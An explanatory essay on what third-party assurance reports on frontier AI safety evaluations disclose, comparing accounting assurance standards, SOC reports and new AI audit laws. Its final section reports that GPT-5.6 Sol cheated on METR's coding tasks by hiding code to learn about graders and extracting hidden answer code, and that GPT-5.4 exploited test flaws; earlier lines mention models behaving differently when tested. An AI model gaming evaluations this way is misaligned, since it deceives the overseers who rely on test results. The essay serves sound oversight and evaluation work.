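# What third-party assurance reports on AI safety evaluations should disclose, and how readers interpret them

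## What a third-party assurance report is, and who writes them for frontier AI

A third-party assurance report is one in which an independent party states what it examined, the criteria it used, and what it concluded, so that others can decide how much to rely on the thing examined. The most familiar example is the auditor's report on a company's annual accounts. Outside organisations now write similar reports about frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and about the companies that build them. The practice is recent, and OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), dates its use of independent evaluations to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023.

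An assurance report involves three parties. The developer makes a claim and is responsible for it. The assessor, an outside organisation, examines the claim. The reader, who may be an insurer, a government department, a firm choosing a model or a member of the public, has to act on it. Readers have good reason to discount a developer's word about its own product, but they cannot check the claim themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An assessor is useful to the extent that it sees more than the reader can and has less at stake than the developer.

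### From a claim to a conclusion

Suppose a developer claims that its model's safeguards block help with biological weapons. An assessor can't check this claim while "help" and "block" are undefined, so the assessor first needs criteria, which are the benchmarks for judging the subject. These may come from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own safety framework, which describes the capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do about them. For example, the framework might set a limit that a skilled attacker can extract a usable step towards a weapon in at most one attempt in a thousand.

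The assessor then gathers evidence through individual tasks called procedures. It might rerun the developer's tests, have its own biologists try to get round the safeguards, confirm that the tested version is the one customers use, and interview the engineers. The assessor bases its conclusion about the claim on the resulting scores, transcripts, logs and notes.

The last step is harder than it looks. Suppose the biologists make 4,000 attempts and three succeed. The observed success rate is 0.75 in a thousand, which is within the limit. But if the attempts are independent, three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 1.9 in a thousand (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval), which is well above the limit. If none had succeeded, the upper end would be about 0.75 in a thousand, and the assessor could be much more confident that the true rate is within the limit.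 Neither calculation shows that the biologists tried what a real attacker would try.

Similar doubts arise across the field. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, gives the example of a biological test that covers knowledge of pathogens. A high score might mean that the model can help make a weapon, or only that it understands general microbiology well. The Forum therefore describes a form of review in which outsiders follow the developer's reasoning from test results to safety claim and look for unstated assumptions and weak inferences.

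The choice of criteria also limits what a favourable conclusion can mean. Brundage and colleagues compared three sources of criteria across four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Company policies covered information security fully and the other three in part. The frontier AI laws of California and New York left out social harms, while the European Union's code of practice covered them in part and the other three fully. A company could therefore comply fully with one set of criteria and still have an unexamined problem that another set covers.

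Accountants have standard terms for how much assurance an assessor gives. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the assessor expresses it as a positive opinion that the safeguards meet the criteria. Limited assurance rests on less work, and the assessor usually states that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the safeguards fall short. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the assessor reports the procedures and factual findings but gives no opinion or assurance. For the imaginary biologists, an agreed-upon procedures report would list the 4,000 attempts and the three successes, and readers would draw their own conclusions. An assurance report would include the assessor's conclusion, and auditing standards specify how much of the underlying work it must then describe.

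### Testing a model and vouching for a claim

Outsiders mostly publish evaluation reports about AI models. These record what a model did on a test, whereas an assurance report gives a conclusion on whether a claim holds. Brundage and colleagues make much the same distinction. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. They use "assessment" to cover both, and define an audit as a systematic assessment by a qualified party that aims to provide assurance.

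A score on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is an evaluation result. It could become evidence in an assurance report on the biological-weapons claim, but someone would have to argue that it is relevant, which evaluators say is difficult. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models recognise a test and behave differently during it. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce nonetheless counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has. In an assurance report, the assessor is supposed to explain how well they think the results support the claim despite these limits.

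Some outside work does start from a claim. The Frontier Model Forum sorts third-party assessments by function. In confirmation, the assessor checks how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow. In robustness testing, the assessor tests the same safety claims with methods it chooses. The third function, supplementation, gives the developer extra expertise or staff, and the Forum describes it as less about evaluating claims. A developer can truthfully report "third-party assessment" after any of these, but the first two give readers much more evidence about the developer's claims.

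The external review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models is a borderline case of third-party assurance. Anyone can download and retrain these open-weight models, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious actor could retrain one to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, a threshold in the company's safety framework. OpenAI ran the worst-case experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results, since few organisations outside the large laboratories could have repeated the experiments. Over several weeks, the reviewers received records of the test runs and details of the retraining. Their recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had declined the rest. The reviewers had a definite question and criteria, and they scrutinised the evidence, but OpenAI describes receiving recommendations from them rather than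 an opinion at a stated level of assurance.

### The organisations that do the work

Nonprofits write many of the best-known reports. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has published a report on GPT-5. Its measurements include the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Apollo Research, which tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own), has published a report on OpenAI's o1. SecureBio covers biology, and the security firm Irregular has published an assessment of GPT-5. Transluce also works in this field, and Stosz, its head of governance, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators.

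The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have also tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that the developers then fixed.

Commercial firms are entering the field with more money. In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced a partnership that will place "embedded evaluators" inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). NPR notes that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools, a potential conflict of interest that the companies' press releases did not address. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm,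 sells accredited AI assurance services. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Avani Desai, discusses who audits the auditors.

Very little of this output carries a formal level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They mainly tested what models can do and, increasingly, what models tend to do, and seldom looked at how the company governs risk. Developers' system cards, the documents they publish when releasing a model, often omitted the methods and sometimes did not name the outside evaluator. The paper argues for more auditing, and its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who may have reason to emphasise the gap, though they are also describing the limits of their own field.

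The paper does note exceptions, counting METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach the lowest of its proposed AI Assurance Levels. That review covered a developer's argument about risk, whereas an ordinary evaluation report covers a model's score.

The reports also have no agreed form. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what the reports include or omit, although several organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions with questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, acknowledges that the results of capability evaluations are difficult to compare because there are no technical standards for them.

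### The laws and the accord

When outside assessment was a private arrangement, the assessor and the developer decided what the report contained. Illinois has changed that by requiring independent audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to do so, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires such audits.

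The statute, SB 315, is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its audit requirement covers "large frontier developers", which train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, such a developer must retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section. That section requires the developer to follow its own published safety framework, so the developer will have written some of the audit criteria. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level assistance with biological weapons, so an auditor may well examine a claim like the one above.

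The Act requires the auditor to state in the report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations, assess internal controls in detail, list the personnel involved, disclose conflicts of interest, and set out "the methodology of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed". The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

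Illinois thus requires a conclusion and some account of the work. The section does not specify how detailed the account of methodology must be, so it could be a single page or an inventory of every test. The section also does not name a level of assurance. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which allow for more than one level, so the first auditors will have considerable discretion over both the level of assurance and the detail they report.

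NPR reported in the autumn of 2026, after Illinois had enacted its law, that no law mandates third-party evaluations or specifies how extensive they should be. This is consistent with the Illinois law, which will require outside audits of compliance but not outside testing of each new model. From 2028, however, large developers must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk.

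In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on third-party checks of AI systems, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, due by January 1, 2029, after which no unregistered person may conduct a "covered" AI audit. In the July 2025 version of the bill, that meant an audit required by state statute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The state agency must also post information that registered auditors provide, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. The 2025 version required auditors to supply details about themselves and their protocols. A reader could learn from such a registry who an auditor is and how it works, but not necessarily what its audits found.

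At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the commitments, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports. None of the four commitments mentions publishing them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no single testing method.

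In the government's own reviews of frontier models, the same issue arises earlier, with the criteria. The administration had not made public the voluntary framework behind those reviews when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 9, 2026) urged the president to release it.

In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. NPR reports that the Act recommends but does not require outside evaluation for large developers. An EU rule requiring developers to publish outside evaluation reports could therefore affect only those that had commissioned one.

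The first mandatory audits are due in 2028, but the form of the report is still undecided. Among people who favour outside assessment, some want the public report to list every test performed, so that anyone can judge the work. Others want it to give a conclusion at a stated level of assurance and want only readers qualified to interpret the list of tests to see it.

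## What auditing standards make a report say about the work performed

Auditing standards differ over how much of the assessor's record of the work readers should see. Some accountants' reports give a conclusion without listing the tests, others list the tests without giving a conclusion, and one common format gives both, but only to certain readers. A detailed record exists in every case. The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), the international standard for assurance outside financial statements, requires the assessor to keep a file from which an experienced practitioner with no connection to the job could understand the procedures, their results and the main judgments.

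Many countries adopt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies, and the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, writes the standards for most other assurance work.

### The audit report on a company's accounts

The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) confirms that an audit of accounts gives reasonable assurance. Auditors describe the work in nearly the same words for every company. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the report opens with the opinion that the accounts present the company's position fairly, "in all material respects". An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. In the next section, "Basis for Opinion", the auditor states that it assessed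 the risks of material error and fraud, performed procedures in response, examined evidence "on a test basis", and evaluated the accounting principles, the significant estimates and the overall presentation.

Audit reports on a regional bank and an aircraft manufacturer describe the auditor's work in the same sentences. Neither report shows how many invoices the auditor checked or how many were wrong. The international standard, ISA 700 (Revised), also relies on standard wording.

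The IAASB's guidance on other assurance work notes that procedures can vary without limit and that the variations are hard to communicate clearly and unambiguously, which is one reason for leaving the tests out of a report. The standard wording also refers to public standards. When an auditor states that it followed PCAOB standards, a reader can look up what that involves.

The drawback is that such a report contains little about the particular audit. In 2017 the PCAOB adopted changes to make the report more relevant to investors, mainly by adding a section on critical audit matters. The PCAOB said this section should inform investors about which matters required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment and how the auditor responded. A critical audit matter must also relate to material accounts or disclosures, and the auditor must have told the company's audit committee about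 it or been required to. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one such matter.

Suppose a company values a business it has bought at $2 billion, based on its own ten-year sales forecast. The auditor might report this as a critical audit matter because a small change in the forecast would remove much of the value. It would then describe how it addressed the matter, perhaps by comparing earlier forecasts with actual sales and having a valuation specialist recalculate the figure. Under AS 3101, the auditor can choose to describe its approach, give a brief overview of its procedures, indicate their outcome, offer key observations, or combine these. Readers may therefore learn how the auditor checked the $2 billion figure without learning the outcome of those procedures.

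A reader who sees a whole paragraph on the $2 billion figure may infer that the auditor has vouched for that figure separately, when the auditor did the work to support a single opinion on the accounts as a whole. AS 3101 therefore provides an introduction in which the auditor states that it is giving no separate opinions on critical audit matters and that describing them does not alter its overall opinion. The auditor may not use language that implies a separate opinion or plays down its responsibility for the matter. It also may not use a critical audit matter to avoid an unfavourable opinion. If the $2 billion figure is materially wrong, the auditor must say so in the opinion itself.

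The PCAOB also does not expect these paragraphs to include information that the company has kept private, unless readers need it to understand why the matter was critical or how the auditor addressed it.

ISA 701, the international counterpart, calls them key audit matters and similarly guards against separate opinions. Under either standard, an auditor who finds no such matters must state that there are none. According to the XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter for accounting and audit, the IAASB was planning in late 2024 to use key audit matters for more openness about fraud, but had dropped a proposal that auditors state when none of their key audit matters related to fraud. Readers would have to infer this from the absence of a paragraph on fraud.

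### Why limited assurance needs a summary

The IAASB's general standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), is a closer fit for AI. It covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information, and one of its examples is compliance with a law. The IAASB published it in December 2013, and it took effect for reports dated on or after December 15, 2015. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) reproduces a version updated in July 2022. The IAASB's (2026) amendments on the use of outside experts apply to engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

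ISAE 3000 requires every report to include "an informative summary of the work performed", whether the assurance is reasonable or limited. The summary is usually more detailed for limited assurance, even though the assessor has done less work, because limited assurance covers a wide range of work.

For reasonable assurance, the assessor has to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Readers can infer something about the amount of work from this threshold, though it is imprecise. For limited assurance, the work only has to increase readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The assurance can fall anywhere from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, and the IAASB says the level can't ordinarily be expressed as a number.

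Two assessors can both truthfully report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that a developer broke its safety rules, even if one spent three days interviewing managers and looking at quarterly totals and the other spent two months testing the controls. Because the conclusions are worded identically, readers can tell the two reports apart only by their descriptions of the work. The IAASB gives this as its reason for requiring such a description.

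An assessor giving limited assurance may rely more on asking staff questions and comparing figures, and less on testing controls or getting evidence from outsiders. It may also examine fewer items. If something looks odd, the assessor may only need to ask about it and weigh the answer against what it already knows.

In a limited-assurance report, the assessor must state that the work was less extensive than for reasonable assurance and that the level of assurance is therefore "substantially lower". The guidance also suggests naming some procedures that readers would expect at the higher level but that the assessor did not perform. It acknowledges that a full list may be impossible, because an assessor who has done less work also understands less about where the risks are.

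The IAASB says that in most cases the assessor won't detail the entire work plan, but that the summary should not be so short as to be ambiguous, or "written in a way that is overstated or embellished". "We rigorously tested the safeguards" is both ambiguous and overstated. A reader can better judge the work from "We sent 400 requests on prohibited topics, in English only, over two days in May", and can see that the safeguards might be weaker in other languages. The right amount of detail depends on the developer, the engagement and what readers have come to expect.

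#### The newer rule for sustainability reports

The IAASB took a narrower approach in ISSA 5000, its standard for assurance on companies' sustainability reports. The standard requires a section headed "Summary of Work Performed" only for limited assurance, according to the text reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). The section must describe the nature, timing and extent of the procedures well enough for readers to understand the assurance obtained. The IAASB issued the standard in November 2024, according to its *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025). It becomes mandatory for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, or for information reported as at a specific date from then on, though assessors may apply it earlier.

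A reasonable-assurance report under ISSA 5000 does not need a summary of the work performed and looks much more like an ordinary audit report. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* explains that the board used ISA 700, the standard for audit reports on financial statements, as its guide because it expected companies to combine their financial and sustainability reporting. An assessor giving reasonable assurance on an AI developer's safeguards under ISAE 3000 would therefore have to summarise the work, but would not have to do so when giving the same level of assurance on the developer's carbon emissions under ISSA 5000.

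The board also put the warning about "substantially lower" assurance directly after the conclusion, because it thought people were more likely to notice it there. Most respondents to its consultation agreed, but some wanted extra guidance or educational material to reduce the expectation gap, the difference between the assurance readers think they are getting and the assurance the assessor meant to give. The board kept this layout and stressed that people should read the whole report, including the summary. Experiments can test whether they do so and what they take from it.

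Respondents strongly opposed a requirement to add key audit matters to sustainability reports. Some thought a section on selected difficulties alongside a summary of all the work would confuse readers of a limited-assurance report. The board agreed not to require these matters for now, though an assessor may include them voluntarily.

The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) shows where the summary of the work performed goes and what it should generally contain. It gives assessors no full wording to copy, because the board wanted to avoid boilerplate that would be of little use to readers. As a result, two assessors can describe the same work quite differently, which makes their reports harder to compare.

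In the United States, limited assurance outside financial statements usually comes under the AICPA's AT-C 210, which calls the engagement a "review", as opposed to an "examination", the US term for reasonable assurance. Since a 2020 revision, review reports have also had to include an informative summary of the work and a statement that the assurance is substantially lower than in an examination. The conclusion is worded differently, with the accountant typically stating that it is "not aware of any material modifications" that the developer should make to its claim. The US and international standards use different vocabulary but address the same problem in much the same way.

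### Procedures and findings without a conclusion

Agreed-upon procedures reports are the closest thing in accounting to a public list of every test. The client and the accountant agree on the procedures in advance, and the accountant reports each one with its finding. According to the IAASB, regulators, funding bodies and creditors ask for these reports to support documents such as loan or grant applications. The IAASB issued the current standard, *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised), Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, on April 3, 2020, according to South Africa's audit regulator (IRBA, 2020). The standard applies to engagements with terms agreed on or after January 1, 2022.

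Findings in an agreed-upon procedures report must be objectively verifiable and contain no opinions, conclusions or recommendations, according to *The new agreed upon procedure standard* (2022), a summary by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. For example, a charity that has spent a government grant might hire an accountant to compare 40 invoices with its bank records. The accountant could report that 39 matched and that one, for $1,200, had no matching payment, but couldn't add that the spending was "generally in order".

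An agreed-upon procedures report may not give a conclusion because the accountant performs only the tests the parties agreed on. In an assurance engagement, the assessor decides what work the conclusion needs, and may have to do more if something unexpected turns up. ISAE 3000 draws this contrast explicitly. If a charity asked only for checks on its invoices and the fraud was in the payroll, the accountant could do every agreed procedure perfectly and report no problems. The reader therefore has to judge whether the procedures were the right ones.

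The IAASB also tries to stop readers from mistaking a list for an opinion. Its assurance framework tells accountants who write other kinds of report not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately, and to avoid statements that readers could take for a conclusion backed by enough evidence.

Accountants once had to state that these reports were only for the parties that had agreed to the procedures. Forvis Mazars notes that under the revised standard, the accountant decides whether to restrict the report. International standards therefore allow an accountant to publish a list of tests and findings without a conclusion, as long as nobody presents it as assurance.

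### Two reports from the same work

When a company runs payroll, stores data or hosts software for other businesses, each customer wants evidence that the company's controls work, but the company can't let every customer send in its own auditors. AI developers would recognise this problem. In the United States, accountants address it with System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which follow a scheme devised by the AICPA.

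A SOC 2 report covers controls over security and, if the provider wishes, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the opinion also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 2 report also lists the controls, the auditor's tests of them and the results, including any exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work as described.

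A SOC 2 report is a restricted-use report, meant for customers, business partners, regulators and others who know enough about the service and its controls to interpret the results. For instance, an exception in how quickly a provider removes former employees' accounts may matter a lot to one customer and little to another that has its own checks on access. A reader who doesn't know how the systems fit together could easily overreact to the exception or miss its importance.

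A SOC 3 report is for general readers. The auditor uses the same criteria as in a SOC 2 report and gives an opinion, and the provider attests that its controls were effective, but the report leaves out the detailed tests and results. Providers often put the SOC 3 report on their websites and offer the SOC 2 report to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

ISAE 3000 gives assessors similar choices, though it has no matching pair of formats. They can restrict a report to particular readers. They can also write a "short-form" report with only the required elements or a "long-form" one that adds findings, recommendations or the qualifications of the people involved, as long as they keep this material separate from the conclusion. An assessor who shows a conclusion with a symbol must also make a written report readily available, for example through a link.

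### One engagement in four forms

Suppose the developer that claims its safeguards block help with biological weapons now makes a narrower claim, that the safeguards operated as section 4 of its safety framework requires from January 1 to June 30. An assessor plans 12 tests, completes 10, and finds nothing wrong in nine of those. In the tenth, the assessor checks the logs for 60 randomly chosen days against the rule that a filter must screen every request, and finds one exception. On March 12, after a software update, the filter was off for three hours for one group of customers.

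The assessor can't run two tests because the developer's lawyers refuse to let it read stored customer conversations and the developer doesn't provide customers' retrained copies of the model.

#### A reasonable-assurance opinion

If 60 days chosen at random from 181 include one with an outage, the half-year could plausibly include as many as 11 such days (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval), so the assessor can't stop there. It reads the logs for the other 121 days and finds no further outages. It also examines the requests that went unscreened on March 12, finds none about biology, and judges the exception immaterial.

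The assessor then has to decide whether the two missing tests matter. Under ISAE 3000, missing a test doesn't limit the scope of the work if other procedures provide enough evidence. Suppose the assessor uses the filter's own records in place of the conversations, and retrains a copy of the model itself. It can then write:

> In our opinion, the safeguards operated, in all material respects, in accordance with section 4 of the developer's safety framework from January 1 to June 30.

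The summary of work might mention interviews, inspection of logs and attempts to get around the safeguards, but ISAE 3000 does not require the assessor to say how many tests were done or to describe an immaterial exception.

If the assessor had found no substitute for the conversations and thought they could matter, it would have had to qualify its opinion with the words "except for", followed by a description of the gap, or decline to give an opinion if the gap could undermine the whole conclusion. It could not have switched to limited assurance instead, because the IAASB specifically rules out a lack of evidence as a reason to move to that lower level.

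#### A limited-assurance conclusion

Now suppose that the developer asked for limited assurance from the start. The assessor plans the same 12 tests and finds the same exception, but follows it up by asking the engineers whether other updates had switched the filter off. They say no, and their answer fits what the assessor already knows. If the assessor judges that the ten tests are still enough for this level, it can write:

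> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the safeguards did not operate, in all material respects, in accordance with section 4 of the framework.

The summary would matter more here. In it, the assessor might state that it performed ten tests, checked logs for 60 of 181 days and relied on the engineers' answers about the other days. It might add that it did not read customer conversations or test retrained models, both of which it would expect to do for reasonable assurance. A careful reader could then see where the assessor might have missed a problem.

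#### An agreed-upon procedures report

Here the developer and the assessor agree on the 12 tests, and the report consists mainly of entries like these:

> Procedure 7 was to inspect filter logs for 60 randomly chosen days. On 59 days, the logs showed screening for all customer groups. On March 12, they showed none for one group between 09:10 and 12:10.
>
> Procedure 11 was to read 200 stored customer conversations. We did not perform it because the developer did not grant access.

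Nobody checks the other 121 days, because the list of procedures doesn't call for it. A reader who knows statistics could calculate that there might have been 11 days with outages, but couldn't find out whether there were. The list can also be less complete than it looks. If the developer and the assessor amended their agreement to remove the two missing tests, the report would show ten procedures and ten findings.

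#### A SOC 3 style report

The assessor does the same work as for the reasonable-assurance opinion, and the developer publishes its own attestation next to the assessor's opinion:

> In our opinion, the developer's statement that its safeguards operated effectively from January 1 to June 30, based on section 4 of its framework, is fairly stated, in all material respects.

The tests and the March outage go into a separate report for customers and other qualified readers.

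| Form | What the reader learns | What the reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable-assurance opinion | The assessor's positive conclusion, the criteria, the period and the main kinds of work | How many tests the assessor planned or replaced, and that the filter was off for three hours |
| Limited-assurance conclusion | That the assessor noticed no material failure, how far it looked and what it left out | Whether more work would have found a failure, and possibly that there was an outage |
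| Agreed-upon procedures report | The result of each listed test, including the outage | Whether the outage matters, whether the tests were the right ones, and whether the safeguards met section 4 overall |
| SOC 3 style report | The developer's attestation and the assessor's positive conclusion | Which tests the assessor ran and whether any of them found exceptions |

A reader of either positive opinion has to rely on the assessor's judgment that three hours without a filter was immaterial. A biosecurity specialist might disagree, because someone could ask for a great deal of help in three hours, but the specialist would first have to know about the outage. A reader of the procedure list knows about it, but gets neither an independent view of how serious it was nor the follow-up work that would help settle this.

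### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A short audit opinion is useful partly because institutions outside the report oversee the auditor. The auditor states that it is registered with the PCAOB and must be independent of the company under federal securities law. The PCAOB inspects registered firms by reviewing the files for a selection of their audits, and it can discipline the firms. This gives investors some reason to think that the auditor did its tests properly, even if they can't see the tests. Frontier AI assessors have no comparable system of licensing and inspection. California's planned registry of AI auditors is a much smaller step than regular inspection of their work.

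The criteria are also less settled. Accountants have refined the rules for reporting revenue or valuing debts over decades, and companies in the same country generally follow the same ones. ISSA 5000 presumes that criteria are suitable if they are part of a law or come from a recognised organisation that follows a transparent process, unless there are signs to the contrary. This presumption doesn't cover a framework that a developer wrote for itself. If section 4 called only for "robust" screening, two competent assessors could examine the same logs and reach opposite but defensible conclusions. The IAASB warns that without suitable criteria any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". Choosing limited assurance doesn't help, because criteria unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other.

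An auditor who matches an invoice to a payment has good evidence that the payment took place. A failed attempt to get dangerous instructions from a model is weaker evidence that a different attempt would also fail. Where appropriate, ISAE 3000 requires the assessor to describe significant limitations of this kind. The guidance gives the example of controls that worked in the past but may stop working as conditions change, which would clearly apply to a developer that updates its model every few weeks.

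Under ISSA 5000, an assessor who mentions an outside expert's work must not suggest that the expert's involvement reduces the assessor's own responsibility, and may name the expert only if the law requires it. But readers of AI evaluation reports often want to know which biologists or security researchers did the testing, and the Illinois law requires the auditor to list the personnel involved.

AI assessors who aren't accountants can still use ISAE 3000, provided that their firms follow ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as the accounting profession's, and that they identify those requirements in the report. Saying that the work was done "by reference to ISAE 3000" isn't enough, and the IAASB says that such vague wording may mislead readers. Where no specific standard gives guidance on the procedures for a subject, the IAASB suggests that the report's summary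 of the work might be more detailed.

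## The case for listing every test in the public report

An assessor that summarises its work decides which tests its readers hear about. Supporters of full listing want to remove that choice. In the public report, the assessor would name every test it planned, report what happened in each one it ran, and explain why it dropped any others. It could still give a conclusion, but readers could check that conclusion against the full record of tests.

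### What readers can do with a full list

Readers can't dispute a judgment they don't know about, such as the decision in the earlier example that a three-hour filter outage was immaterial. Listing every test also helps readers catch the assessor's own mistakes.

Separate conclusions have already helped outsiders question an audit of a social media platform. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, which gives a separate conclusion on each legal duty. One duty is to send a statement of reasons for each content-moderation decision to a database run by the European Commission. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had complied with this duty. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, points out that X had reported 19,828 automated actions over violations of its terms of service, while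 the database contained no statements in which X reported using automated means. She suspects that the auditor checked whether X sent statements, but not whether they were accurate or complete. If FTI had published only an overall opinion, outsiders wouldn't have known that it had cleared X on this duty.

A list can also show where the assessor did not look. In the first audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on protecting minors and assessing systemic risks, because the Commission was investigating the company. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) argues that the law does not allow auditors to skip a provision for that reason, and that an audit matters most where regulators suspect a problem. He could also show that EY had an alternative, since FTI audited X's risk assessments while the Commission had a proceeding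 open on them.

Gaps would be harder to spot in an AI safety report than in a DSA audit report, where a missing duty stands out because the DSA contains a fixed set of them. There is no complete list of the ways a model might cause harm, so readers can't tell from a list of tests whether the assessor failed to think of others. An assessor could partly fix this by linking each test to a commitment in the developer's safety framework, which would at least show which commitments have no tests.

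The strongest argument for listing every test is that it prevents selective reporting. Suppose a weak safeguard has an even chance of passing any one test. If an assessor runs six independent tests, the chance that the safeguard passes all of them is 1 in 64, so six passes would be good evidence that the safeguard is stronger than that. If the assessor runs 12 tests and reports only six passes, the report would look the same but provide almost no evidence, because even the weak safeguard has about a 61 percent chance of passing at least six.

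The list of tests has to start with the plan, because an assessor who draws it up at the end could leave out the failures. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs DSA audits, requires the auditor to describe all the tests it planned before the audit began and any later changes to its methods. Under a similar rule, a developer and an assessor could not delete awkward tests from the plan without the report showing it.

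Other evaluators also need the details to repeat a test, find its flaws or compare models fairly. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives these reasons in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes. It describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, the score could plausibly fall between 74 and 89 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Another model that scores 87 may therefore be no better, though someone who saw only the two scores would probably pick it.

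### Why the name of a test is too little

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a "50 percent time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time.

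GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three estimates, depending on what it did with the runs in which it detected cheating:

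| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A procedure list could accurately include the entry "Time-horizon test, completed" for any of these results. Even an entry that gave one number could mislead. A time horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so it wasn't a neutral compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Readers need to see all three, and why they differ, to understand that the test was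 inconclusive.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a similar case. METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

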